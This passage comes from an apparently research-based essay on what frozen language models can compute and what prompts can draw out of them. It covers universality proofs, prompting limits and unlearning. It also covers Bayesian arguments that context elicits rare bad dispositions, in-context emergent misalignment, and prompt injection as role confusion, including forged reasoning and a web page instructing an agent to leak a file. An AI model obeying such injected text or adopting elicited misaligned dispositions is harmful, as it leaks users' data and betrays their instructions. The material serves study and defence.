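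Those 29 checks prove that the simulation works for any tape and any number of steps. The software always picks the most probable token, so the model gives the same reply whenever it receives the same prompt. If the memory is correct at the start of one cycle, it is also correct at the start of the next. The proof requires only that the function f(θ, c) has the right value for 29 contexts, so it doesn't depend on a general understanding of how a model with 540 billion parameters behaves, which nobody has.

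Getting those 29 values took some effort. Schuurmans reports that the model's behaviour was brittle, that some other models failed, and that he could not get reliable results from conditionals with an "else" branch. The outer software also has to recognise the assignments in each reply and add or subtract one when the head moves. Schuurmans restricted this software to operations that a finite-state machine can perform, so that it could not do the computation by itself. Even so, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini later wrote in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) that this reliance on outside software weakens the result.

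### One transformer and a prompt for every function

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, did not test an existing model. They designed the weights of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and proved the following about it:

There is a finite transformer Γ that can compute any computable function φ when a suitable finite prompt π precedes the input x. The prompt depends on φ but is the same for every x.

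The order of these phrases rules out some trivial ways of making the statement true. Γ comes before φ, so the network is the same for all functions. It can't store each function separately, because there are infinitely many functions and it has a finite number of parameters. π comes before x, so the same prompt must work for every input, and it can't list all the answers because a function can have infinitely many inputs.

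The network interprets the prompt as a program in a tiny language, with instructions for moving along two tapes, writing a 0 or a 1, and jumping to another instruction if the current square holds a certain symbol. The network has no tapes, so it writes down each step and reconstructs the state of the tapes from this record. The record is a chain of thought, which is the text a model produces on the way to its answer. The language, the record and the answers together need only 23 different tokens. The method is also fairly fast, since a computation of t steps on a Turing machine takes on the order of t log t tokens.

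This construction is the closest anyone has come to writing Turing's universal machine as a transformer. It doesn't show anything about the weights of models that companies have trained, because Qiu and colleagues chose their weights for the purpose. They also assume that the network calculates exactly and can refer back to the whole record, however long it gets. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that such assumptions describe a family of models, with larger models for longer computations, whereas a deployed model has a fixed context window and fixed numerical precision.

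The objection is correct. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot even evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length. Its codes for token positions eventually repeat, and some of its intermediate values become small enough to round to zero. Precision may be a minor obstacle in practice, because the number of bits that Qiu and colleagues need grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. The context window is a more serious obstacle, because it has to hold every step of the computation.

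### A Lag system by hand

A model with a fixed window can process a string of any length if it only has to read a small piece at a time. Lag systems, which Hao Wang described in 1963, compute this way. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a fixed list of rules. At each step, it reads the symbols at the front of the string, finds the rule that matches them, appends that rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol.

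For example, take the symbols a and b and these four rules:

- aa → b
- ab → a
- ba → b
- bb → a

Starting from aab, the system runs as follows.

| String | First two symbols | Symbol appended | String after deleting the first symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| aab | aa | b | abb |
| abb | ab | a | bba |
| bba | bb | a | baa |
| baa | ba | b | aab |

After four steps the string is aab again, so the system repeats this cycle forever. Of the eight possible strings of three symbols, the four missing from the table (aaa, aba, bab and bbb) all enter the same cycle after one step.

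Whatever its rules, the system is limited by the length of its string, which never changes because each step adds one symbol and deletes one. With an alphabet of k symbols, a string of length n can take only kⁿ forms, so a system that doesn't halt must eventually repeat one. The system can't carry out a computation whose intermediate results need more space than its input.

If we change the first rule to aa → bb, the string aab becomes abbb, which has four symbols. Five steps later it is aabbb, which has five, so the memory can now grow. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that Lag systems that read two symbols and append one can do whatever a Turing machine can do with a tape limited to about the length of its input. They also prove that if some rules may append two symbols, Lag systems can do whatever any Turing machine can do.

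The system imitates a Turing machine by using each symbol in the string to represent one square of the tape. The symbol encodes what is written on the square, whether the head is there and in which state, and sometimes a marker that helps to move the head. Symbols leave at the front and return at the back, so the string behaves like a loop of tape that turns past a two-symbol window. A rule can base what it writes for a symbol on that symbol and its right-hand neighbour, so passing the head to the left is easy. To move it right, the system has to send signals around the loop the long way at two different speeds, which Schuurmans and colleagues compare to the hands of a clock. In their construction, moving the head one square on a loop of 100 symbols takes 200 steps to the left and about 980,000 to the right. When the head reaches the end of the tape in use, a rule that appends two symbols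 inserts a blank square.

### Llama-4 and the 1,857 rules

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, translated U15,2 into a Lag system with 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. All but 14 of the rules append a single symbol. The team had already made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro execute such a system, but nobody else could check the result after Google retired the model, so they repeated the work with Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download.

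A pair of tokens represented each symbol, and a system prompt listed all the rules. An automated search then revised the prompt, using feedback on the rules the model got wrong, until the model applied all 1,857 correctly. In each call, the model receives the system prompt and the first two symbols of the string. It outputs one or two symbols and a stop marker. The outer loop appends the symbols to the string, moves the window by one symbol and calls the model again.

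The proof has the same form as the one for Flan-U-PaLM. The model handles each of the 1,857 possible inputs correctly and always gives the same output for the same input, so the simulation can run for any number of steps without an error. The outer software does less than in 2023, because it no longer has to interpret assignments or keep track of the head.

In both cases the model does a very simple job. Llama-4 finds the row that matches two symbols in a table in its prompt and copies out the result. The weights and the system prompt are the same for computing prime numbers as for playing chess, and only the string differs.

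### What the outer loop contributes

These simulations depend on deterministic decoding, storage beyond the context window, and a loop that moves text between the two.

If the software picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, the checks would no longer guarantee anything about a long run. Suppose each application of a rule had an independent one-in-a-million chance of error. The model would then have only about a 38% chance of completing without error the 980,000 steps that move the head one square to the right.

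Viriyasuthee proved that a model with a bounded context and no outside storage is only a finite-state machine.

Giving the model access to longer texts doesn't always lift this limit. Cui and colleagues compare what a fixed model can compute under different ways of managing its context.

| What the outer loop does | What a suitable fixed model can compute with it |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary | No more than a finite automaton |
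| Appends one token at a time to a string of any length and moves the window along | Anything a Turing machine can compute in space proportional to the input |
| Does the same but may append two tokens | Anything computable |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Anything computable |
| Runs programs in a general-purpose language | Anything computable, whatever the model is |

The top row is the compaction that Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI use in long conversations. If these agents had no other way to keep information, they would be finite automata, even though a conversation could continue indefinitely. But they can also save files and run commands. An agent that can run Python (bottom row) is universal because Python is, not because of the model. This was clear without the new proofs, which show that the model can do the processing itself, with only a simple loop around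 it.

The finite limit also doesn't provide a safety margin, because a context window of 200,000 tokens leaves room for a great many harmful computations. A laptop has finite memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton too, and it can still run malware.

### Untrained networks are universal too

To test whether Llama-4 is universal because of its training, Lewandowski and colleagues ran the same 1,857 rules on untrained networks with frozen random weights.

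An untrained, random network can't follow a written system prompt, so the team gave it a codebook that assigns a list of numbers to each of the 249 symbols. To apply a rule, the software looks up the codes for two symbols, feeds them to the network, and rounds the network's output to the nearest code in the book. The team kept the random network fixed and trained two small helper networks to find a codebook for which its outputs were right for every rule.

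The experiments used 30 sets of random weights for each of three types of network: recurrent networks, attention networks (which use the central mechanism of transformers), and a less common type that updates part of itself while it processes a sequence. Once the networks were large enough to work with codes of 64 numbers, every run succeeded, some after only 1,000 rounds of training the codebook. These networks are tiny compared with current language models, whose codes are typically thousands of numbers long.

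The result depends partly on the codebook, which is the only part that anyone trained. At that size a codebook contains about 16,000 adjustable numbers, and the search for it uses all 1,857 rules. But the codebook translates each symbol separately, and a rule depends on two symbols together, so the frozen network has to combine them. The result therefore holds for the system as Lewandowski and colleagues define it. Still, a network needs to contribute little to be universal, since any sufficiently complicated way of combining two codes will do if someone is free to choose the codes.

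Universality therefore doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. A random network of this size has no knowledge of chemistry, software or people and can't produce a sentence, but given the right string, it could carry out any program, including one that designs a toxin or runs a much more capable AI system. The danger would come entirely from the string, and someone who already had that program could run it far faster on an ordinary computer. If a proof of universality justified restricting a model, it would equally justify restricting networks with random weights.

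Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds "programmability", meaning that it becomes easier to find an input that produces the behaviour someone wants. Equally universal models differ enormously in how much the input has to supply, so programmability is a better guide to danger than universality. A person who wants a harmful result from a random network has to supply the entire program. With a trained model, one sentence may be enough, because the weights already contain most of what the task requires.

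### Four meanings of "can do anything"

People who hear that a frozen model is universal may think it can do anything, which could mean computing any function, doing so reliably, displaying any disposition, or causing any effect.

The proofs establish that a frozen model can compute any function. For Flan-U-PaLM and Llama-4, which people have trained and used, this holds if the three conditions are met and time and storage are unlimited. The proof for the transformer of Qiu and colleagues applies to weights designed on paper. A developer who says that a calculation is beyond a model because its weights are frozen is mistaken if the model runs in a loop with enough storage.

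**The proofs do not show that a model is reliable in ordinary use.** The two simulations are perfectly reliable only because the researchers reduced the model's task to a short list of inputs and checked each one. Ordinary use has no such list. Qiao and colleagues tested three models, all much less capable than the best current ones, on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. Each model answered in a single reply and also worked as an agent, which used one call to choose the next operation and another to carry it out. Simple software then wrote the result back into memory. On expressions with 30 operations, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the single replies, depending on the model. But the agent using GLM4.5-air still failed on 216 of the expressions, compared with 352 for the single replies. On short expressions, the agents sometimes did worse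 than the single replies, because one wrong step is enough to make the answer wrong.

Training may also fail to produce an ability that has been proved possible. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised learner that is trained on short chains of thought and then has to continue longer ones. With a fixed alphabet and standard ways of encoding token positions, they can guarantee success only for problems in a class called TC⁰, which very shallow circuits can solve. This class includes deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, but probably not whether a long nested logical formula is true. The difficulty is that the learner has to copy long strings and find the most recent value of something that has changed many times. Kraus and colleagues show that it can learn to imitate any Turing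 machine if each square of the tape has its own label and the chain of thought records every change of value. The Lag simulation instead avoids the problem by never giving the model more than two symbols at a time, so the model's task doesn't get longer as the computation does.

**Displaying any disposition** would mean that the model could be brought to have any tendency, such as deceiving its users or sabotaging their work. A disposition is a pattern in how a model responds across a wide range of ordinary inputs. The proofs cover only 29 inputs in one case and 1,857 in the other, all highly artificial. Two models could pass the same checks and differ in every other respect, including whether they are honest.

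Lewandowski and colleagues write that universality guarantees a prompt for any computable behaviour, so a failure to elicit one is in principle a failure of prompting. This is true if "behaviour" means a function from coded inputs to coded outputs. It doesn't follow that some instruction in plain English would make the model itself deceptive. A universal model could run a program that imitates a deceptive agent, but the deception would belong to the program, as it would if a laptop ran it. Researchers need experiments to find out which behaviours realistic prompts elicit from a given set of weights.

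The proofs concern only computation, but causing any effect also takes authority, as NSO found when it had to break out of the iPhone's sandbox. When Llama-4 runs the universal Lag system, only a string of symbols in a computer's memory changes. Even if that string held a complete plan for emptying a bank account, no money would move unless other software read it and had permission to make the transfer. Freezing an agent's weights can't prevent it from computing something, but its developers can decide whether its outputs reach a bank.

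## What prompts can and cannot draw out of fixed weights

A universal model can carry out any computation given the right string, but people who worry about agents usually have ordinary inputs in mind, such as an instruction, a web page or a handful of examples. What these inputs can make a model do depends heavily on what training has put into the weights, and it differs for skills, knowledge and dispositions.

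### Reachable behaviour

If C is the set of contexts that could occur in practice, the reachable behaviour of weights θ is the set of outputs f(θ, c) for all c in C, excluding outputs too improbable to matter. Freezing the weights fixes f and θ but not C. An operator who connects a search tool adds contexts to C, so the reachable behaviour can grow while the weights stay the same.

The definition requires only that a suitable input exists, and finding out whether one does can be very hard. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt of limited length makes a given transformer produce the desired answers, even for a single question and answer. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every case. Testers who search for a harmful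 prompt and fail have therefore not shown that none exists. The result doesn't give defenders much protection either, because it concerns the hardest cases and an attacker needs only one prompt that works on one model.

A prompt can supply a fact the model lacks. It can also describe a skill, but the model has to be able to follow the description. A prompt can shift a disposition only by changing which patterns in the weights the model continues.

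### Selecting skills and teaching them

Transformers process text in layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from other positions, and attention shares, which add up to 1, determine how much it takes from each. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) work out how adding a prefix, which is extra material in front of the input, changes these shares in the first layer. If a position gave a share A of its attention to another position before the prefix was added, and now gives a share p to the prefix, the old share becomes A × (1 − p).

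Within a layer, a prefix reduces the attention a word gives to the other words in the input but doesn't change the ratios between them. For example, if a word gave 50% of its attention to one word and 10% to another, a prefix that takes 40% leaves them with 30% and 6%, which is still five to one. The prefix also changes the layer's output, but a prefix of one position always shifts it in the same direction, whatever the input is. Fine-tuning, or training the weights further, can completely change how attention is distributed.

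Petrov and colleagues tested prefix-tuning, in which an optimiser sets the numbers for a prefix in every layer instead of choosing words. Every written prompt corresponds to such a prefix, but most prefixes correspond to no text. So if prefix-tuning cannot get a model to do a task, a written prompt of the same length cannot either.

A very small transformer trained to sort ten digits into ascending order did so correctly 91% of the time. Fine-tuning taught it to sort into descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not change that. Another small model had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) with nothing in the input to indicate which one to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. The prefix only had to select one of these tasks, and it raised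 accuracy to between 90% and 98%.

Prefixes can also combine skills. With a prefix, a larger model trained on the same four tasks reached 93% on sorting the digits and then adding one to each, a combination it had never practised. But the prefix scored 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. A weight change with exactly as many adjustable numbers as the prefix reached 92% on this task in a smaller model trained the same way, so the task itself is not hard.

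*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li et al., 2025) finds similar limits using probability theory. Ideally, a model trained on many kinds of sequence starts with a range of hypotheses about the source of a text and shifts its predictions towards those that best fit the evidence. A prompt adds evidence, and a long enough one can lead the model to any single hypothesis to which training gave some probability. Prompting may fail if the target is a mixture of several hypotheses or requires behaviour unlike anything in training.

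Genewein and colleagues demonstrated the problem with mixtures on small networks that predict coin flips. In training, each coin's chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, the ideal prediction for the chance of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose someone wants the network to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt of six flips with one head, the ideal prediction is 2/8, or 25%. After a prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads, it is exactly 20%, and a few more flips hardly change the prediction.

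Now suppose the coin is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. A good predictor would keep both possibilities open and decide between them after a few flips, but no prompt makes the network do this. A prompt with mostly tails commits it to a low chance of heads, one with mostly heads to a high chance, and an even mixture to a 50% chance, which is wrong for either coin. In the experiments, fine-tuning all the weights achieved the best possible performance on this target, but no prefix did, even when the optimiser could use arbitrary numbers instead of flips.

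These networks are tiny, and both papers are cautious about applying the limits to large models. A prefix can partly redirect attention in later layers, and an agent's context can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, whereas the prefixes in these experiments had between one and 25 positions. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as a new skill for a large model. Llama-4 followed the Lag system in its prompt, although its training very probably did not include those rules. Unlike the sorting model, it already had general skills such as looking things up and following written rules, and many apparently new tasks need little more than that.

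One limit does hold for models of any size, because it follows from counting the possible prompts. If a prompt, a question and an answer are each one token long and the vocabulary has ten tokens, there are ten possible prompts but ten billion ways to assign answers to the ten questions, so most of these assignments have no prompt that produces them. Covering them all requires prompts at least ten tokens long, which is as long as the list of answers. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that, for some sets of questions, no transformer has a suitable prompt for every possible set of answers if the prompt's length can grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. This is compatible with the universal transformer of Qiu and colleagues, whose prompts can be as long as necessary. The limit also rules out few of the behaviours people fear, since attackers don't usually want an agent to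 reproduce an arbitrary table of answers.

### Optimising the prompt instead of the weights

Prompts may mainly select and combine skills, but *GEPA* (2025) reports that optimising them outperformed reinforcement learning, a form of further training that adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt scores. The paper's prompt optimiser, also called GEPA, runs an AI system on sample tasks, uses the records of its reasoning and tool calls to write a diagnosis of what went wrong, and then proposes and tests changes to the prompts. It also combines lessons from different prompts that did well. GEPA learned much faster than a reinforcement-learning method that used 24,000 attempts, and it finished with a substantially higher score. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, it improved accuracy by 12% over MIPROv2, previously the leading prompt optimiser.

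This doesn't contradict Petrov and colleagues. Reinforcement learning can only reward a good attempt if the model sometimes produces one, so both methods were probably finding better ways to use skills the model already had. A written lesson also carries more information than a score. If an attempt fails because the model ignored an error message, a sentence in the prompt can address that mistake, whereas a low score doesn't identify it. The result is good evidence that prompts can bring out as much of an existing skill as a fairly large amount of training can, but not that they can replace training where the skill is missing.

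Changes to the scaffold can have equally large effects. SICA, for example, tripled its software-repair score this way. Measuring a frozen model's skill with one prompt and one scaffold is therefore likely to underestimate what the model can do.

Optimised prompts can also fail on new tasks. Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt's results on sample tasks reliably carry over to new tasks of the same kind only if the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. A prompt of several thousand tokens tuned on 50 examples may work well on those examples but poorly on most others.

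### Supplying knowledge that training left out

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data, or try to remove it after training, which researchers call unlearning. If this works and the weights then stay fixed, the model might seem to lack that knowledge permanently.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect removal does not achieve this, because a user can put the knowledge back through the context. In their example, a developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers and removes every trace of the concept. The model still knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can enable it to reason about tigers by describing a big, striped cat. The developer could also remove "striped", but then the model would not understand zebras. Dangerous knowledge in chemistry likewise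 builds on harmless knowledge that a useful model has to keep.

Shumailov and colleagues offer an argument but no experiments. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on several language models trained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary data, and others from data without documents that a filter had linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. To avoid working with dangerous material, the researchers tested the models on related but fairly harmless facts.

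The filtered models lacked the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove. On the version of the test that left the least room for guessing, they scored no better than chance, and giving them 16 other questions with answers made little difference. This gap in knowledge also persisted through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

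O'Brien and colleagues then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They tested the models on these questions with and without the relevant abstract in the context. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all performed well when they had the abstract.

The questions were meant to be trivial for any layperson who had the abstract, so this experiment shows only that a model can find and use a fact stated in its context. Practical expertise involves combining many facts, some of them unwritten, and the experiment did not test whether a model can acquire that from its context. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right document with a search tool could read it without a model's help. The greater concern is a model with strong general skills that can interpret scattered technical documents for a user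 who could not. The models in this study were too weak to show how well that would work.

Another safeguard, circuit breaking, was more effective at stopping the models from using the abstracts. It trains a model further to disrupt its internal processing of harmful subjects, and models trained this way tended to fail on questions even when the answer was in the context. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models, even on unrelated Wikipedia text, which gives developers a good reason to keep the weights fixed and private. In these tests, filtering and circuit breaking together resisted questions accompanied by the abstract, but no combination of defences resisted someone who could both fine-tune the model and supply the abstract.

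Filtering seems to work less well on dispositions than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Some prompts drew bad behaviour from these models more easily than from models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on scientific facts because each fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model that has never seen them can't guess it, whereas being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge.

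### How context brings out a rare disposition

Developers usually deal with bad dispositions by training the model to behave well, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if such training makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it, some prompt will bring it back. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

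P = a × P₋ + (1 − a) × P₊

P is the probability the model gives a text, P₋ is the text's probability under an unwanted component, and P₊ is its probability under a well-behaved one. The weight a is the unwanted component's share before any prompt. Such a model works like a publisher who randomly picks one of two authors to write a whole book. A reader who has seen the first chapter can better guess who the author is, and therefore what the next chapter will say.

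Bayes' rule gives the odds of the unwanted component after a context c:

odds = a/(1 − a) × P₋(c)/P₊(c)

If a is 0.001 and each piece of context is twice as likely under the unwanted component as under the other, the odds of the unwanted component start at 1 to 999 and double with each piece.

| Pieces of context | Odds of the unwanted component | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
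| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3% |
| 8 | 256 to 999 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 to 999 | 80% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 999 | 99.9% |

Someone who tried only five pieces of context would probably conclude that the model was safe. Training that makes the component a thousand times rarer helps little, because ten more pieces offset the reduction. But if a is exactly zero, the odds stay zero however much context someone adds.

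Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log 1/a + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β measures how strongly each sentence favours the unwanted component on average, and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that component's. The weight a appears only inside a logarithm, so reducing it adds little to the required prompt length. Other common precautions also lengthen the required prompt without making it impossible. Starting the context with an instruction to behave well raises the required length in proportion to the instruction's length. Generating n answers and picking the best adds only log n to the sum in the brackets.

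Wolf and colleagues prompted Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with RLHF, with sentences typical of an unwanted trait. After about three sentences, the model began to show the trait itself, and a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated that β, which measures how easily a prompt can single out the bad behaviour, was a fifth as large in the model before RLHF. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

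### Are language models really mixtures?

Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, so the equation by itself assumes almost nothing. The theorem's stronger assumptions are about the components. Text from the unwanted component has to remain distinguishable from the other's, sentence after sentence, and the unwanted component has to keep behaving badly whatever prompt it receives. A language model gives practically every sentence a probability above zero, including appalling ones, but a tiny chance of one appalling sentence doesn't imply a component that would keep producing them. Whether a is above zero in the sense the theorem needs depends on the model and the behaviour.

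Wolf and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that training data comes from many sources that behave differently. Nobody knows how to extract such components from Llama 2, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used that as a stand-in.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models update in this way, using Llama-3.1-8B and two other models of about the same size. Each main test used one persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and 1,000 statements that the model could say it would or would not make. The researchers put up to 128 answers typical of the persona into the context and measured the probability that the model's next answer would also fit the persona. As they added answers, this probability rose slowly, then sharply,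 and then levelled off, much as in the table above.

They also shifted the models' internal activations towards or away from the persona. This had the same effect as changing *a*, making the sudden rise come after fewer or more examples. A formula based on Bayes' rule, tested at intervention strengths that the researchers had not used to fit it, predicted the models' behaviour with a correlation of 0.98.

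The results also correct the worked example. Each new example counted for less than the one before, so the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. If it grew with the square root, 100 examples would provide only as much evidence as ten equally weighted ones. Harmful prompts would therefore need to be longer, but this doesn't protect the model. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their argument still holds when the evidence per sentence gradually declines.

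A bigger problem is that Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours they expected the models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. That makes sense for measuring the whole curve, but the study therefore can't show how many bad behaviours context can bring out in a typical model. Their work supports the mixture as a description of how context brings out a disposition the model already has, but it doesn't establish that every model has every disposition. No number of harmless answers can show whether a disposition's weight in the mixture is zero or only very small.

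### Misalignment from a few examples

In the experiments so far, the context contained examples of the behaviour it brought out. Examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers first observed it in models fine-tuned on such examples, but examples in the context can cause it without any fine-tuning.

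Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight pieces of bad advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports, into a model's context. They asked it 64 other questions, many of which had nothing to do with money or danger, and counted how many answers were coherent but clearly misaligned. Another model scored the answers, and people checked a sample without knowing which condition each answer came from.

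The same advice, word for word, appeared in one condition as examples of how the assistant answers and in another as documents to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time with the documents, and about 30 percentage points more often with the examples. The gap was almost as large on the 35 questions furthest from the subject of the advice. A further experiment with the investment advice varied the presentation more finely.

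| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same manner | 68.0% |
| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same manner | 52.3% |

In terms of the mixture, bad advice is strong evidence about how the assistant behaves if the assistant appears to have written it and the context calls for more advice like it. If someone else wrote it, it is evidence about that person. The harmful text was necessary for the effect but not sufficient, so a filter that only counts harmful sentences in the context would poorly predict what the model does next.

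Models also differ a great deal. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of only 10.9 points with the investment advice, and several other recent models showed none. This is encouraging, but eight examples are not many. If each were as strong as a piece of context in the worked example, together they would raise a component with a weight of one in a million to a probability of only about 0.03%, and it would almost certainly not show up in 64 questions.

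Liu and colleagues measured the models' written answers to questions, but an agent that gives reckless investment advice will not necessarily make reckless trades. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) therefore measures a model's stated beliefs and its choice of tool calls separately. It also distinguishes deliberate attempts at persuasion from material that builds up while an agent reads or does research.

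Liu and colleagues also presented the same advice either as the model's own earlier answers or as text returned by a tool, each time with a request to continue in the same manner. Grok largely resisted the tool version. Gemini followed both, even though text from strangers usually enters an agent's context through its tools.

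## Why a language model does not separate instructions from data

An agent that reads a web page has to use the information on it without obeying any instructions a stranger has put there. Models often fail at this. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. It works on a model with frozen weights because the model receives instructions and data in the same form. Developers can train a model to treat the two differently, and recent training has made attacks much harder, but the tendency this produces is weaker than the barrier between code and data in a processor.

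### One sequence of tokens

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The operator's system prompt describes the assistant's job, the employee's message contains the request, and a tool returns the text of the emails. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the retrieved data. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on. An injection is direct if the attacker's text arrives in u and indirect if it arrives in d. In an indirect injection, the user is innocent and the attacker may need only the user's email address.

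Jailbreaks overlap with injections but are a different kind of attack. A jailbreak is meant to get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse, whereas an injection overrides the instructions of an operator or user, and may involve something as harmless-looking as forwarding a file. Injections also occur outside laboratories. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and an attack that took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything.

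The model receives s, u and d as a single sequence of tokens. The scaffold first passes them to a formatting library as messages with roles such as system, user and tool. The library puts markers around each message to indicate its role, joins the messages into one string and converts the string to tokens. The emails are now ordinary tokens between two markers, drawn from the same vocabulary as the tokens of the system prompt. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

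An attacker can't easily forge the markers. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a well-written library keeps each message within its role, so an email that imitates a marker remains part of the email. The weak point is that even a genuine marker has no guaranteed effect. A processor that enforces non-executable memory blocks anything stored there from running, but a transformer has no equivalent step. A role marker is one more piece of context, and its effect on the output depends on the trained weights and all the other tokens. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

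AI companies rank the roles by authority, as OpenAI does in Codex. Damianakis and Psounis summarize these rankings as placing tool outputs and web pages last, with no authority. Models learn in training to follow this ranking and usually do, but nothing in their calculation enforces it.

### Style can outweigh the label

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models represent roles internally. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's own reasoning and its final answer. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the role from the models' activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

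They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On average, the probe assigned the model's reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was still 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside the markers for a user's message. Text that sounds like reasoning therefore produces much the same internal state as text labeled as reasoning, even when it is labeled as a user's message.

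Agents face the same conflict when a web page contains text written in the style of a user. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool markers. Across four models, the probes gave this text a 76–88% probability of coming from the user and never more than 20% of coming from a tool. In a further 1,000 trials, an agent read a web page containing a request to leak a file, with the same request but different surrounding text each time. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe gave the request the lowest probability of coming from the user, and 70% of the time in the group where it gave the highest.

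A probe can detect information that a model doesn't use, so the link between probe readings and successful attacks matters more than the percentages for the conversations. An experiment with forged reasoning suggests that this link is causal. When the researchers reworded the forgeries to keep the same argument but no longer sound like the target model, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The researchers probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may keep roles apart better.

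Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly resist injections by recognising the kinds of attack that appeared in their training, rather than by keeping track of where text came from. If so, models should do well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones, and tests of defences have largely shown this pattern.

### The comparison with memory attacks

Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, argue that prompt injection closely resembles attacks that corrupt a program's memory. In both cases, the attacker can write any valid input, and the system does not strictly separate data from instructions. They note that one short, widely known phrase could override the system prompt on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

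Applied to frozen weights, the comparison runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: The machinery is fixed, whether it is read-only code or a model's weights.

Premise 2: An attacker supplies some of the data that the machinery processes.

Premise 3: This data affects which of the machinery's existing abilities come into use, in what order and on what.

Premise 4: Some of the resulting combinations are behaviour that the designers did not intend.

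Conclusion: Fixing the machinery does not prevent unintended behaviour.

The first two premises hold for an agent, and outsiders supply far more of an agent's input than of a voting machine's. Premise 3 also holds, but more loosely. The file server that Hu and colleagues attacked copied and added numbers as usual, but at addresses the attacker had chosen. Similarly, an email assistant can search a mailbox, write a summary and send a message, all of which its operator wants. An injected email only has to make it search for something else and send the result to someone else. But a model's skills vary with the wording and the surrounding text, whereas a gadget does exactly the same thing each time.

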